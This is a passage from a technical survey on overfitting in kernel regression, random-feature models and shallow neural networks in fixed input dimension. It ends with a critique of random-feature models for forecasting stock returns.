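In almost every example of benign overfitting so far, the input dimension d or the number of weak directions grew with the sample size n. In a real task d is usually fixed, and collecting more data only packs the training inputs closer together. An infinitely wide random-feature model with λ = 0 is kernel regression without a penalty. With d fixed, noisy labels and most standard kernels, its excess error stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

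### Why fitted noise does not become negligible

If n random inputs fill a bounded region of d-dimensional space, neighbouring inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. At each training input, an interpolating function differs from the true value by the full label error. If the function is smooth on the scale of the spacing, it differs by a similar amount throughout a ball around the input whose radius is a fixed fraction of n^(−1/d). As Buchholz (2022) explains in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, each ball then contributes an error of order 1/n, so the n balls together contribute a constant.

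The Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖) shows this in one dimension. When the training inputs are close together, its minimum-norm interpolant is nearly a straight line between each pair of neighbours. At a fraction t of the way from one input to the next, the label errors ε₁ and ε₂ change the prediction by about (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂, which has variance τ²[(1 − t)² + t²]. The average of this variance over t is 2τ²/3. Adding more samples creates more line segments but does not reduce the average variance on each.

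In the proportional limit, by contrast, a new input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so an error in any one training label hardly affects the prediction there.

### Lower bounds on the error

Narrowing the Laplace kernel as n grows confines each label error to a smaller ball, but it does not make interpolation consistent in a fixed odd dimension. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved this in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, assuming a smooth nonzero target on the unit ball and label errors of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess error exceeds a positive constant for all kernel widths c simultaneously, so choosing c from the data does not help either.

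The proof divides the values of c into two ranges. If c is at most a fixed multiple of n^(1/d), the kernel is wide enough for the label errors to spread as described. If c is larger, the fitted function falls towards zero between the training inputs, and its integrated square is at most two thirds of the target's. For uniformly distributed inputs, the mean squared error is therefore at least (1 − √(2/3))², or about 3%, of the target's mean square.

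Buchholz extended the result to Sobolev kernels. The norm of a Sobolev kernel with smoothness s measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order s. The theorem applies when the noise is Gaussian and s lies between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, so the theorem covers it in every dimension above two.

Very smooth kernels are harder to handle because some training inputs lie very close together. The proof needs an upper bound on the norm of the minimum-norm fit, and one way to get it is to place a small bump at every training input. A bump of height 1 and width δ has a squared norm of order δ^(d−2s), so n bumps of width n^(−1/d) have a total squared norm of order n^(2s/d). But the closest two of n random inputs are only about n^(−2/d) apart, and a bump that narrow has a squared norm of order n^(4s/d−2). When s exceeds d, this one term exceeds the total for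 n bumps of typical width, and the bound no longer constrains the fit much near most inputs. Buchholz conjectured that smoother kernels fail too.

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) proves that ridgeless regression is inconsistent for inputs on a regular grid, where no two points are unusually close. The result covers a class of translation-invariant kernels that includes the Gaussian, and it holds for every nonzero target and every choice of bandwidth.

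Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mind the spikes* that overfitting can do harm even without exact interpolation. Under Buchholz's conditions, a function has excess error of at least a constant times τ² if its training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm fit's. This covers gradient descent stopped late and ridge regression with a very small penalty.

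On the sphere, Haas and colleagues removed the upper limit on s for kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. Their bound applies for every penalty λ up to order n^(−2s/d). The eigenvalues of these kernels decay like i^(−2s/d), so a penalty no larger than roughly the n-th eigenvalue is too small for consistency. Larger penalties make comparable kernels consistent, which suggests that this threshold is sharp. The result covers the kernels of many infinitely wide ReLU networks, whether training adjusts all the layers or only the last.

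In February 2026, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, went beyond kernels. They measured derivatives by the average of their p-th powers, for any finite p ≥ 1. Except at p = 2, finding the minimum-norm fit is then no longer a linear problem. They considered every interpolating function whose norm is at most g times the minimum. If s lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, the excess error is at least

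C g^(−pd/(sp − d)),

where C does not depend on n. The bound holds with any chosen probability below one, once n is large enough.

Shrinking the bumps from width n^(−1/d) to a fraction q of it multiplies the norm by q^(−(sp−d)/p) and the volume they occupy by q^d. Eliminating q from these two factors gives the exponent in the theorem. With d = 5, p = 2 and s = 3, halving the width raises the norm by only 41% but cuts the volume by a factor of 32. Interpolants with much smaller errors may therefore have only slightly larger norms, but the minimum-norm rule does not select them.

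| Work | Kernel or norm | Dimension and inputs | Noise | Lower bound on the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Zhai | Laplace, any width | Odd d, random inputs | ±1 | Positive constant |
| Buchholz | Sobolev, d/2 < s < 3d/4, bandwidth below 1 | Any fixed d that allows such s, random inputs | Gaussian | Positive constant |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Translation-invariant, any bandwidth | Any fixed d, grid | Noisy labels | Does not tend to zero |
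| Haas and colleagues | Angle-dependent Sobolev, any s > d/2 | Any fixed d, sphere | Variance at least τ² at every input | Constant times τ², in expectation |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | Sobolev norms with any finite p ≥ 1, d/p < s < 1.5d/p | Any fixed d that allows such s, random inputs | Sub-Gaussian labels, suboptimal with at least a fixed probability at every input | C g^(−pd/(sp−d)) |

### How large the error is

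None of these theorems gives a useful value for the constant. Mallinar and colleagues estimated the limiting error from the kernel's eigenvalues μᵢ, using the formula with the effective penalty κ from linear regression. When the spectrum is fixed and n grows, κ goes to zero and the model learns every fixed direction completely. Only the noise term remains, and the test error including label noise tends to the limit of

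τ²/(1 − D/n), where D = Σᵢ μᵢ²/(μᵢ + κ)².

For a power law μᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, replacing the sums by integrals gives D/n → 1 − 1/α, so the test error tends to ατ² and the excess error to (α − 1)τ². Slower decay lowers the error because it spreads the fitted noise over more directions, with a smaller share in each.

| Eigenvalue decay at λ = 0 | Example | Limiting test error, label noise included |
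|---|---|---|
| 1/(i (log i)^α), α > 1 | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension | τ² (benign) |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | Laplace kernel, with α = (d + 1)/d | ατ² (tempered) |
| i^(−log i) or faster | Gaussian kernel | Infinite (catastrophic) |

For the Laplace kernel, the predicted excess error is τ²/d. This prediction approximates the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. In one dimension it gives τ², which is 50% higher than the 2τ²/3 from the straight-line calculation. In simulations on spheres of different dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues found a decline proportional to 1/d but could not tell whether the constant was 1 or smaller.

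They also tested the power law directly, with 10,000 Gaussian features and noise variance 1. At n = 1,024, the test error was close to α over a range of exponents. In another experiment, they fitted pure noise on spheres. The Laplace kernel's error levelled off, the Gaussian kernel's error diverged, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 made the Gaussian kernel benign. The divergence began at larger n in higher dimensions. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, the Gaussian kernel did not behave catastrophically even with a million samples, so the limit in n can be a poor guide to behaviour at realistic sample sizes.

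Neural networks also showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large convolutional network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs after flipping some of the training labels. As n grew, the error on correctly labelled test images settled at a positive level. Across their classification experiments, this level roughly equalled the fraction of flipped labels, which is also the limit for the nearest-neighbour rule when the classes are otherwise clear-cut. Even when the correct label was the same for every input, three-layer networks trained on as many as 360,000 noisy samples did not learn to predict it everywhere.

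The timing of the harm suggests that noise causes it. In a regression experiment with noise variance 1, the test error came close to the optimum early in training. It began to rise when the training error fell below the noise variance, the point at which the network had to start fitting noise.

### Adding a narrow spike

The calculation with shrinking bumps suggests a remedy, which is to let the model fit the noise with much narrower bumps than it uses for the signal. Haas and colleagues did this by adding a second kernel to a standard smooth kernel K:

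K(x, x′) + ρ exp(−‖x − x′‖/h).

If the width h is much smaller than the distance between the closest two training inputs, the spike adds almost exactly ρ times the identity to the kernel matrix. The coefficients are then (K_n + ρI)⁻¹y, where K_n is the matrix of the smooth kernel at the training inputs, as in ridge regression with penalty ρ. The spikes vanish away from the training inputs, so the model's prediction is that of the ridge regression almost everywhere. At training input i, the spike adds ρ times the i-th coefficient, which is exactly the ridge regression's residual, so the model interpolates the training data.

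With n = 1,000 inputs on the unit interval, the closest pair is typically about 10⁻⁶ apart. Spikes of width h = 10⁻⁷ add about nhτ² = 0.0001τ² to the excess error, compared with 0.67τ² for the Laplace kernel alone. Haas and colleagues proved that with suitable ρ and h, the excess error tends to zero in any fixed dimension. For Sobolev targets, it does so at the same rate as well-tuned ridge regression, up to logarithmic factors.

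This does not contradict the negative theorems. Some of them allow the bandwidth to depend on the data, but a single bandwidth must fit both signal and noise. The spiked kernel has two widths, and its interpolant has a much larger norm in any fixed Sobolev space than those theorems allow.

A random-feature model can produce the same kernel through its activation function. For inputs of length one and standard normal weights, replace σ(u) by

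σ(u) + √(2ρ) sin(√2 u/h + π/4).

The sine is a random Fourier feature with a very high frequency. It adds ρ exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h²) to the kernel, and its interaction with a standard activation such as the ReLU is negligible when h is small.

Haas and colleagues tested a version of this for networks in which all the weights are trained. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle, using a ReLU with an added sine wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100. An ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, but the modified one interpolated with nearly optimal test error. Removing the sine from the trained network left a smooth function close to the target. Other amplitudes and frequencies performed worse, and Haas and colleagues do not know how to design such activations for more complex networks and data.

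Benign overfitting therefore does not require high input dimension. The predictions are protected if part of the model can absorb label errors without changing the predictions at other inputs. The spike plays the same role as the many weak directions in linear regression, which Barzilai and Shamir call the noise-fitting coordinates. In high dimensions, the nonlinear remainder of an ordinary activation acts as a spike, but when d is fixed, it eventually stops doing so because more data bring the inputs too close together.

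Fitting the noise brings no benefit in the spiked model, since the good predictions come from the underlying ridge regression, and ρ needs the same tuning as a ridge penalty. The fit is also benign only in mean square. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025) proves that, for bounded kernels, minimum-norm interpolation is always inconsistent in certain norms slightly stronger than the mean-square norm. For Sobolev kernels, these norms also measure fractional derivatives.

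### Finite width

*Ridgeless Regression with Random Features* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2022) compares ridgeless random features with kernel regression on each side of the threshold. For N > n, it bounds the gap to the kernel interpolant by a term of order 1/N, with a constant that grows like N/(N − n). Extra width therefore brings the model closer to an inconsistent predictor. If the features are Gaussian, the random weights only add variance, as in the model on the sphere. A finite width above n then cannot avoid the harm, because its expected error is at least as high as that of the infinitely wide model.

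For N < n, the limited width acts like a ridge penalty, which disappears as N approaches n.

The finite-width formula based on kernel eigenvalues gives the excess error for noisy labels. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, this error tends to τ²N/(n − N) below the threshold and to τ²[α − 1 + n/(N − n)] above it as n grows with N/n fixed. The following values are for α = 2.

| N/n | Limiting excess error |
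|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11τ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00τ² |
| 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 2.00τ² |
| 10 | 1.11τ² |
| ∞ | 1.00τ² |

The second descent still occurs, but the excess error falls only to τ². A model with one feature for every ten samples has an excess error of about τ²/9, and if N grows more slowly than n, the excess error goes to zero.

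## Shallow networks whose first layer is trained

So far the features have not depended on the data, and training has only fitted their coefficients. When training also changes the first-layer weights wⱼ, two properties that the exact theory relies on no longer hold. The weights come to depend on the labels, so they are no longer independent random vectors. The training loss is also no longer convex, so the solution has no closed form and depends on the starting point and the algorithm. The theorems below avoid these difficulties by analysing only a single gradient step, by assuming that the inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, or by making the network so wide that its weights barely move.

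### The spike that one gradient step adds

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, start from a random-feature model with its output divided by √N. The weight vectors wⱼ are random with length about 1, and the output coefficients aⱼ are random with size about 1/√N. Ba and colleagues take one gradient step on the wⱼ, freeze them, and then fit the output coefficients by ridge regression on n fresh samples, so that the new features are independent of the regression data. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target h(β·x) depends on the input only through its component along a single unit vector β. As before, n, d and N grow in proportion.

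The network's output is close to zero at the start, so its errors are simply the labels. A step of size s therefore changes wⱼ by

s aⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The derivative σ′ has mean μ₁, the constant that measures the linear part of the activation. Replacing σ′ by its mean gives the same vector for every neuron, up to a factor:

wⱼ becomes wⱼ + sμ₁aⱼb, where b = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The step thus adds a rank-one matrix, called a spike, to the weights. Ba and colleagues prove that the rest of the gradient is smaller by a factor of about √n, ignoring logarithmic terms.

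The vector b is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. Let h₁ = E[G h(G)] for a standard normal G, and let v be the variance of the labels, which have mean zero. The cosine of the angle between b and β then tends to

h₁/√(h₁² + vd/n).

For the target sin(β·x) without label noise, the cosine is 0.68 with n = d samples and 0.95 with n = 10d. If the target has no linear part, then h₁ = 0, b points in a random direction, and the step does not help.

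### How large the step must be

If s stays constant as N grows, each weight vector moves by only about 1/√N. Gaussian equivalence then still holds, so the network can learn only the linear part of the target, but it learns that part better. Ba and colleagues prove that the step lowers the test error for every n/d and N/d if μ₁ and h₁ are both nonzero.

This gain disappears as N/d grows. The squared components of the initial weight vectors along any given direction add up to about N/d, while a constant step adds only a fixed amount along b, so the spike is negligible in a very wide network.

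Larger steps add nonlinear features. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) expands σ in powers of sμ₁aⱼ(b·x), the shift that the spike causes in σ's input. Each power gives a rank-one term. The k-th term has norm of order √n sᵏN^((1−k)/2), while the original feature matrix has norm of order √n. The k-th power of b·x therefore becomes distinguishable from the original features once s is larger than N^((k−1)/(2k)), provided σ has a degree-k component.

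| Step size s | Shift inside each neuron | Functions of b·x that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant to N^(1/4) | N^(−1/2) to N^(−1/4) | Linear |
| N^(1/4) to N^(1/3) | N^(−1/4) to N^(−1/6) | Linear and quadratic |
| N^(1/3) to N^(3/8) | N^(−1/6) to N^(−1/8) | Up to cubic |
| Order N^(1/2) | Constant | All degrees at once |

Moniri and colleagues also computed how much the test error drops. In the first row (for steps that grow with N), the drop is the squared cosine times h₁² times a factor that does not depend on the target. In the second row, the error drops further by the fourth power of the cosine times h₂² times another such factor, where h₂ is the coefficient of the target's quadratic part. The fourth power is about 0.2 and 0.8 for the two cosines above, so learning the quadratic part requires a good estimate of β.

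An experiment tested this with n = 1,000, N = 500 and d = 300 on two targets with the same linear part, one with label noise of variance 1 and the other with a quadratic part of variance 1. For step sizes up to about N^(1/4), the errors on the two targets fell together. For larger steps, the errors separated because the network had begun to learn the quadratic part.

### The error after a large step

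With s of order √N, the spike changes the input of every neuron by an amount comparable to its original size. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, derived the limiting error for this case. (They write the same step size as order d because they scale the gradient differently.)

Suppose that all the aⱼ are equal at the start and that the gradient step uses many more than d samples, so that b is parallel to β. Let z = β·x. Feature j is then σ(wⱼ·x + tz), where t measures the strength of the spike. For a fixed value of z, the usual Gaussian replacement works:

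μ₀(z) + μ₁(z) wⱼ·x + μ\*(z) gⱼ, with μ₀(z) = E σ(G + tz) and μ₁(z) = E Gσ(G + tz).

The three constants of the random-feature model have become functions of z. The excess error for noiseless labels is

E[(h(z) − Aμ₀(z) − Bzμ₁(z))² + Q₁μ₁(z)² + Q₂μ\*(z)²].

A and B describe how strongly the fitted network uses the two functions of z available to it. Q₁ measures the network's dependence on irrelevant directions of the input, and Q₂ is the mean squared output coefficient. These four numbers solve a system of equations that depends on n/d, N/d, λ, the activation and the target. Without a spike, μ₀ and μ₁ are constants, and the model reduces to the random-feature case.

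The best possible error is therefore the distance from h to combinations of μ₀(z) and zμ₁(z). If σ is the error function erf, these are multiples of erf(tz/√3) and z exp(−t²z²/3). For the target sin z with t = 1, the best linear function of z leaves 15% of the target's variance unexplained, and random features cannot do better than this in the proportional limit. The best multiple of μ₀ leaves 5%, and the best combination of both functions leaves 0.7%. Cui and colleagues show that with the best λ the error lies between 0.7% and 5% for every fixed n/d.

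Their simulations with actual networks used tanh activations, a sine target and d = 2,000. The untrained network's error stayed well above that of the best linear predictor, but after the gradient step it could fall below it. Using more samples for the step lowered the error further.

For some targets the remaining error is zero. If σ and h are both erf, choosing t = √3 makes μ₀(z) equal to the target. Ba and colleagues prove that the error after the step is then at most of order d/n once n/d is large enough, while fixed random features always leave about 9% of the variance unexplained. In their setup the output coefficients are Gaussian, so t varies across neurons, and the ridge regression can rely on neurons with suitable values of t. Their general upper bound includes a term ten times the error of the best such construction, so it proves an advantage over fixed features only for some pairs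 of activation and target.

Varied output coefficients help more generally. If the aⱼ start with k different values, the network can combine up to 2k functions of z instead of two. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) fitted ReLU networks to a tanh target and found that the error fell as k rose from one to two to four.

Cui and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method. Dandi and colleagues proved it for λ > 0, odd and sufficiently smooth activations, and a gradient step that uses at least d^(1+ε) samples for some ε > 0. When the number of samples is only proportional to d, the rest of the gradient makes the weights vary more in some directions than in others. The formula ignores this variation, but its close agreement with simulations suggests that the effect on the error is small.

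Results for several gradient steps are less complete. Ba and colleagues prove Gaussian equivalence for any fixed number of constant-size steps, so none of these networks beats the best linear predictor in the limit. In their simulations, the equivalence could fail after longer training. Cui and colleagues left the case of several large steps to future work.

These theorems compare trained features with random ones and require a positive ridge penalty. They show that fixed-feature results can understate what a network of the same size learns, even after one training step. They do not establish benign overfitting or a second descent, nor do they show that large width or zero ridge is better.

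### Training until the noise is fitted

Benign overfitting describes a network at the end of training, and a network can reach a perfect fit without learning new features. If the network is very wide and its output is suitably scaled, each weight hardly moves, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Training is then kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, and the earlier results for kernels apply. A theorem about trained networks adds to these results mainly when it holds outside this kernel regime.

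*Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and Gretton, 2021) studies networks with a random, untrained first layer, although its title could suggest otherwise.

*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proved a benign overfitting result for classification outside the kernel regime. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to other data distributions. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) announced a theorem for regression within the kernel regime. In all three papers, only the first layer is trained and the output coefficients are fixed.

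| Work | Network | Width N | Dimension and sample size | Outside the kernel regime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues, 2022 | Smoothed leaky ReLU, logistic loss | Any, even 1 | d at least of order n² log n and n‖m‖² | Yes |
| Frei and colleagues, 2023 | Leaky ReLU, logistic or exponential loss | Any even number | Inputs nearly perpendicular | Yes, but the decision boundary is linear |
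| Park and colleagues | ReLU, square loss | Much larger than d⁵, with Nd much larger than n | n at least a large multiple of d | No |

The last row is for a nearly linear target, and other targets need larger n and N.

### Classification with nearly perpendicular inputs

The leaky ReLU is max(cu, u) with a slope c between 0 and 1. The 2022 theorem uses a smoothed version and the two-cluster model from the section on maximum-margin classification, in which an input from class ±1 is ±m plus noise. A small constant fraction η of the labels is wrong, and an adversary may choose which ones. If ‖m‖² is at least of order log n, gradient descent drives the training loss towards zero, and the test error on noisy labels is at most

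η + 2 exp(−n‖m‖⁴/(Cd))

for some constant C. When n‖m‖⁴/d tends to infinity, this is benign overfitting in the strict sense.

The proof shows that the losses of all samples stay within a constant factor of each other. Because the inputs are almost perpendicular, a gradient step on one sample raises that sample's score but hardly affects the others. The score rises more for samples with larger losses, so their losses fall faster and the wrongly labelled samples never dominate training.

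The learned direction is therefore close to an average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. As with the linear classifier in this model, the mean score of a new input is about (1 − 2η)‖m‖²√(n/d) standard deviations from zero. The exponent comes from the square of this number.

Ignoring constants, the theorem requires a dimension d of about seven million for 1,000 samples. At that dimension, ‖m‖² must be well above 84 for the bound to be useful and at most about 7,000 to satisfy the condition on d. The parameters outnumber the samples because d is large, not because the network is wide, and with N = 1 the network is a linear classifier.

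These networks leave the kernel regime. The first gradient step changes the weights, relative to their initial size, by at least a constant times ‖m‖, and the weights grow without limit as the loss goes to zero. But the 2023 paper shows that the decision boundary can still be linear. If the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, a trained leaky ReLU network of any even width has exactly the same decision boundary as a linear classifier with weight vector Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the coefficients sᵢ are positive and similar in size.

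For a slope of c = 1/2 and inputs of equal length, the theorem requires the squared length to be at least 24n times the largest inner product between two inputs. No weight sᵢ is then more than 4.8 times another. With 1,000 isotropic Gaussian inputs, meeting the length requirement takes roughly 15 billion dimensions. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, but data in most applications are far from meeting them.

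According to *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024), all earlier theorems on benign overfitting in shallow networks need nearly perpendicular inputs, which in standard data models means d of order n² log n or more. The same paper mentions a 2024 result on benign overfitting for classes arranged in an XOR pattern, which no linear classifier can predict well, so not every known example has a linear decision boundary.

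### The regression claim

Park and colleagues compare a network trained on the sample with a hypothetical one trained on the whole population, assuming bounded labels and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. They state that if the target is nearly linear, both the training error and the excess error are at most ε after a training time of 8d log(2/ε). That would be benign overfitting in the strict sense for a finite ReLU network, though without learned features.

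However, the bound on the training error, exp(−t/(4d)) at training time t, conflicts with a condition of the theorem when the labels are coin flips of ±1. In that case, the training error starts at 1 and initially falls at a rate of about 2/n, because the neural tangent kernel of an input with itself is 1/2. The bound requires an initial rate of at least 1/(4d), which is possible only if n ≤ 8d. But the theorem also assumes √n − C√d ≥ (2/√5)√n, which requires n to be at least about 90d even with C = 1. The result therefore remains a claim that needs a corrected proof.

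The difficulty is that learning a linear target takes time of order d, while fitting independent noise takes time of order n. Much longer training might still lead to benign overfitting, since interpolation with suitable fixed kernels on the sphere is benign for polynomial targets when d grows with n.

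## A disputed application: forecasting stock returns

Stock returns are a hard case for overparameterised models because almost all of their month-to-month variation is unpredictable. Yet *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reported that ridge regression on thousands of random Fourier features could time the US stock market after training on as few as 12 months of data. It advises analysts to use the largest model they can compute. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, and economists have since disputed what such a model learns.

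The inputs are 15 standard monthly predictors, including the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate, inflation and the previous month's market return. Kelly and colleagues compute up to N = 12,000 cosines and sines of random combinations of these predictors. A ridge regression without an intercept then fits the last n = 12, 60 or 120 monthly returns, each divided by recent volatility, and forecasts the next one. With n = 12, the largest model has 1,000 times as many features as training observations.

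They judge the forecasts mainly by a trading strategy that holds the market in proportion to the forecast. The strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Its alpha is the average return left after subtracting what a fixed holding of the market would have earned, and its information ratio is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the remaining return. Doubling every forecast changes neither ratio, so a model with a large squared error can still have a good Sharpe ratio, much as a classifier can be accurate even if its scores are far too small.

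With 12 months, 12,000 features and λ = 1,000, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.47 and an information ratio of 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9 (values above about 2 count as significant). Performance generally rose with N/n, apart from a dip near the interpolation threshold at small λ. But ridge regression on the 15 original predictors, with the same λ, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 and an information ratio of 0.33. The case for the extra features is that they gave more accurate forecasts, smaller worst losses and an information ratio of 0.26 relative to that linear strategy.

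### The argument for more features

Kelly and colleagues assume that the return is a linear function of a large set of features plus independent noise. The coefficients are random, with mean zero and equal variance, so every feature carries a little of the signal. The analyst uses only N of the features, and the omitted ones act as extra noise, like unobserved inputs in linear regression. Their theorem is that, in the proportional limit and with the best λ, both the accuracy and the Sharpe ratio increase with N until the model includes all the features.

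The theorem requires the omitted features to be almost uncorrelated with the included ones. It also keeps the true model fixed as the fitted model grows. If the true model instead always has as many coefficients as the fitted model, with the total signal unchanged, performance falls as N grows.

Without a penalty, and with uncorrelated features of equal variance, the strategy's expected return rises until N = n and then stays constant. Beyond that point, the Sharpe ratio improves only because the positions become less volatile. Kelly and colleagues found "extraordinary agreement" between their theoretical curves and the stock market data, but several of those curves have the same shape when there is no signal.

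### A second descent with nothing to learn

Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables and the returns are pure noise with mean zero and variance τ². The correct forecast is always zero, so the fit has no bias. The expected excess error of the minimum-norm fit is then τ²N/(n − N − 1) well below the threshold and τ²n/(N − n − 1) well above it. These are the finite-sample versions of the variance terms in the linear regression formula. For n = 12 they give the following values.

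| N | N/n | Excess error, in units of τ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 1 | ∞ |
| 24 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The model has learned nothing, but its error falls by a factor of about 1,000 between N = 24 and N = 12,000 because its forecasts shrink towards zero. The model with no features is still the best. A falling error curve therefore does not show that a wide model has found a signal.

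Random Fourier features are correlated in practice, so the error stops falling sooner. The infinitely wide model's forecast is a weighted sum of the n past returns. When returns are pure noise, its excess error is τ² times the expected sum of the squared weights, which stays positive.

### No gain over the historical average

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, looked for this pattern in the stock market data. They used the same 15 predictors, with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, between 2 and 12,000 features, and 100 independent draws of the random frequencies. Unlike Kelly and colleagues, they included an intercept. For every window, the ridgeless model's error peaked at N = n, then fell and levelled off. But a model with λ = 10⁹ had a lower error at every width, and its forecasts were practically identical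 to the historical average, which is the mean return over the training window. With 12 months and 12,000 features, the ridgeless model's squared error was about 1% higher than that of the historical average.

Guo and colleagues prove that if all the true slopes are zero, the best ridge penalty is infinite and the test error tends to the noise variance. For isotropic features, this follows from the best penalty in linear regression, λ = τ²γ/r² with γ = N/n, which goes to infinity as the signal r² goes to zero. More generally, without signal the slope estimates have no bias at any λ, and an infinite penalty removes their variance, leaving only the intercept, which is estimated by the historical average.

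The ridgeless model does not improve on the 12-month average in squared error, although that average is an easy benchmark to beat. The volatility-scaled returns have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of about 1. If they were independent, estimating the mean from 12 months would add 1/12 ≈ 0.08 to the error, whereas always forecasting zero would add only 0.16² ≈ 0.03.

### Effective degrees of freedom

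Guo and colleagues also object to using N/n as the measure of complexity. They prefer the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the observed returns. For ridge regression with an intercept, the number is

1 + Σⱼ mⱼ/(mⱼ + λ),

where the mⱼ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix of the features. It falls to 1 as λ goes to infinity. At most n − 1 of the eigenvalues are positive, so with 12 months the number never exceeds 12, even with 12,000 features. (Guo and colleagues give N + 1 as the limit for λ → 0, but this holds only below the threshold.)

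The formula also shows that the effect of a given λ depends on the number of features. Within each window the features have variance one, so for N = 12,000 the eigenvalues add up to roughly 12,000, an average of about 1,100 across the 11 positive ones. A penalty of 1,000 then leaves up to about 7 effective degrees of freedom. For 15 predictors of variance one, the eigenvalues add up to only 15, and the same penalty leaves little more than the intercept. A performance curve drawn at fixed λ therefore compares models whose effective penalty weakens as the number of features grows.

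When Guo and colleagues chose λ by validation, the median effective degrees of freedom were about 2.5 for windows of 12 months, 21 for 60 months and 41 for 120 months. With 12-month windows, validation selected the largest allowed penalty in 48% of months. This is weak evidence against a signal, because each choice was validated on a single month. That month's return usually lies far outside the range of the candidate forecasts, so validation will often select one of the two extremes whether or not there is a signal.

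### The missing intercept

If returns were pure noise with mean zero, the trading strategy would earn nothing on average, so the zero-signal calculation does not explain a Sharpe ratio of 0.47. The critics attribute that ratio to the recent average return, which the model can capture in more than one way.

One way involves the missing intercept, which Jonathan Berk criticised in 2023 and Daniel Buncic in 2025. A model without an intercept has to reproduce the average return through its features. Many of the predictors barely change within a year, so their cosines and sines are nearly constant and can serve as an intercept. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud defended the omission by arguing that the mean monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. But the regressions use returns divided by their volatility, and these scaled returns have a mean of 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

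A forecast with an intercept is the historical average plus a contribution from the centred features, which are the features minus their window average. Guo and colleagues separated these two parts. Fitting centred features without an intercept gives their contribution alone. The table uses a 12-month window and 12,000 features over 1931–2020, when holding the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51.

| Forecast | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of alpha | The same, also controlling for the historical average |
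|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0.43 | 2.70 | |
| No intercept, λ = 1,000 | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| No intercept, ridgeless | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| Intercept, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Intercept, ridgeless | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| Centred features only, λ = 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Centred features only, ridgeless | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

With an intercept, the strategy is close to a bet on the historical average, and the features add little. The historical average explains less of the original model's performance. That model has no intercept, and its strategy returns have a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.5 with those of a bet on the historical average. *Is Complexity Virtuous?* (Elmore and Strauss, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.975 between the 12-month average and forecasts made with a large penalty.

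The historical average was a good timing rule only in the earlier data. Its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.00 in 1931–1974 but only 0.93 in 1975–2020. In the later period, none of the 12-month models in these comparisons matched the market's Sharpe ratio.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the features in each window with a block from a randomly chosen period. The real features forecast less accurately than the random blocks in all 100 repetitions. The 120-month results are less one-sided, since the ridgeless model's alpha stays significant over the full sample (t = 2.25) after controlling for the historical average. They discount this result because it disappears in each half of the sample and when λ is chosen by validation.

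Buncic's other objection is to how Kelly and colleagues averaged over the random frequencies. They computed the Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 draws and then averaged the ratios. Buncic found that performance no longer rises with N if one averages the forecasts first. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is effectively a large model. Their reply fits the theory of random features on the sphere, where averaging over independent weights removes the same variance as extra width does. It weakens Buncic's comparison as evidence against large models, but it does not address the role of the historical average.

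### Similarity and momentum

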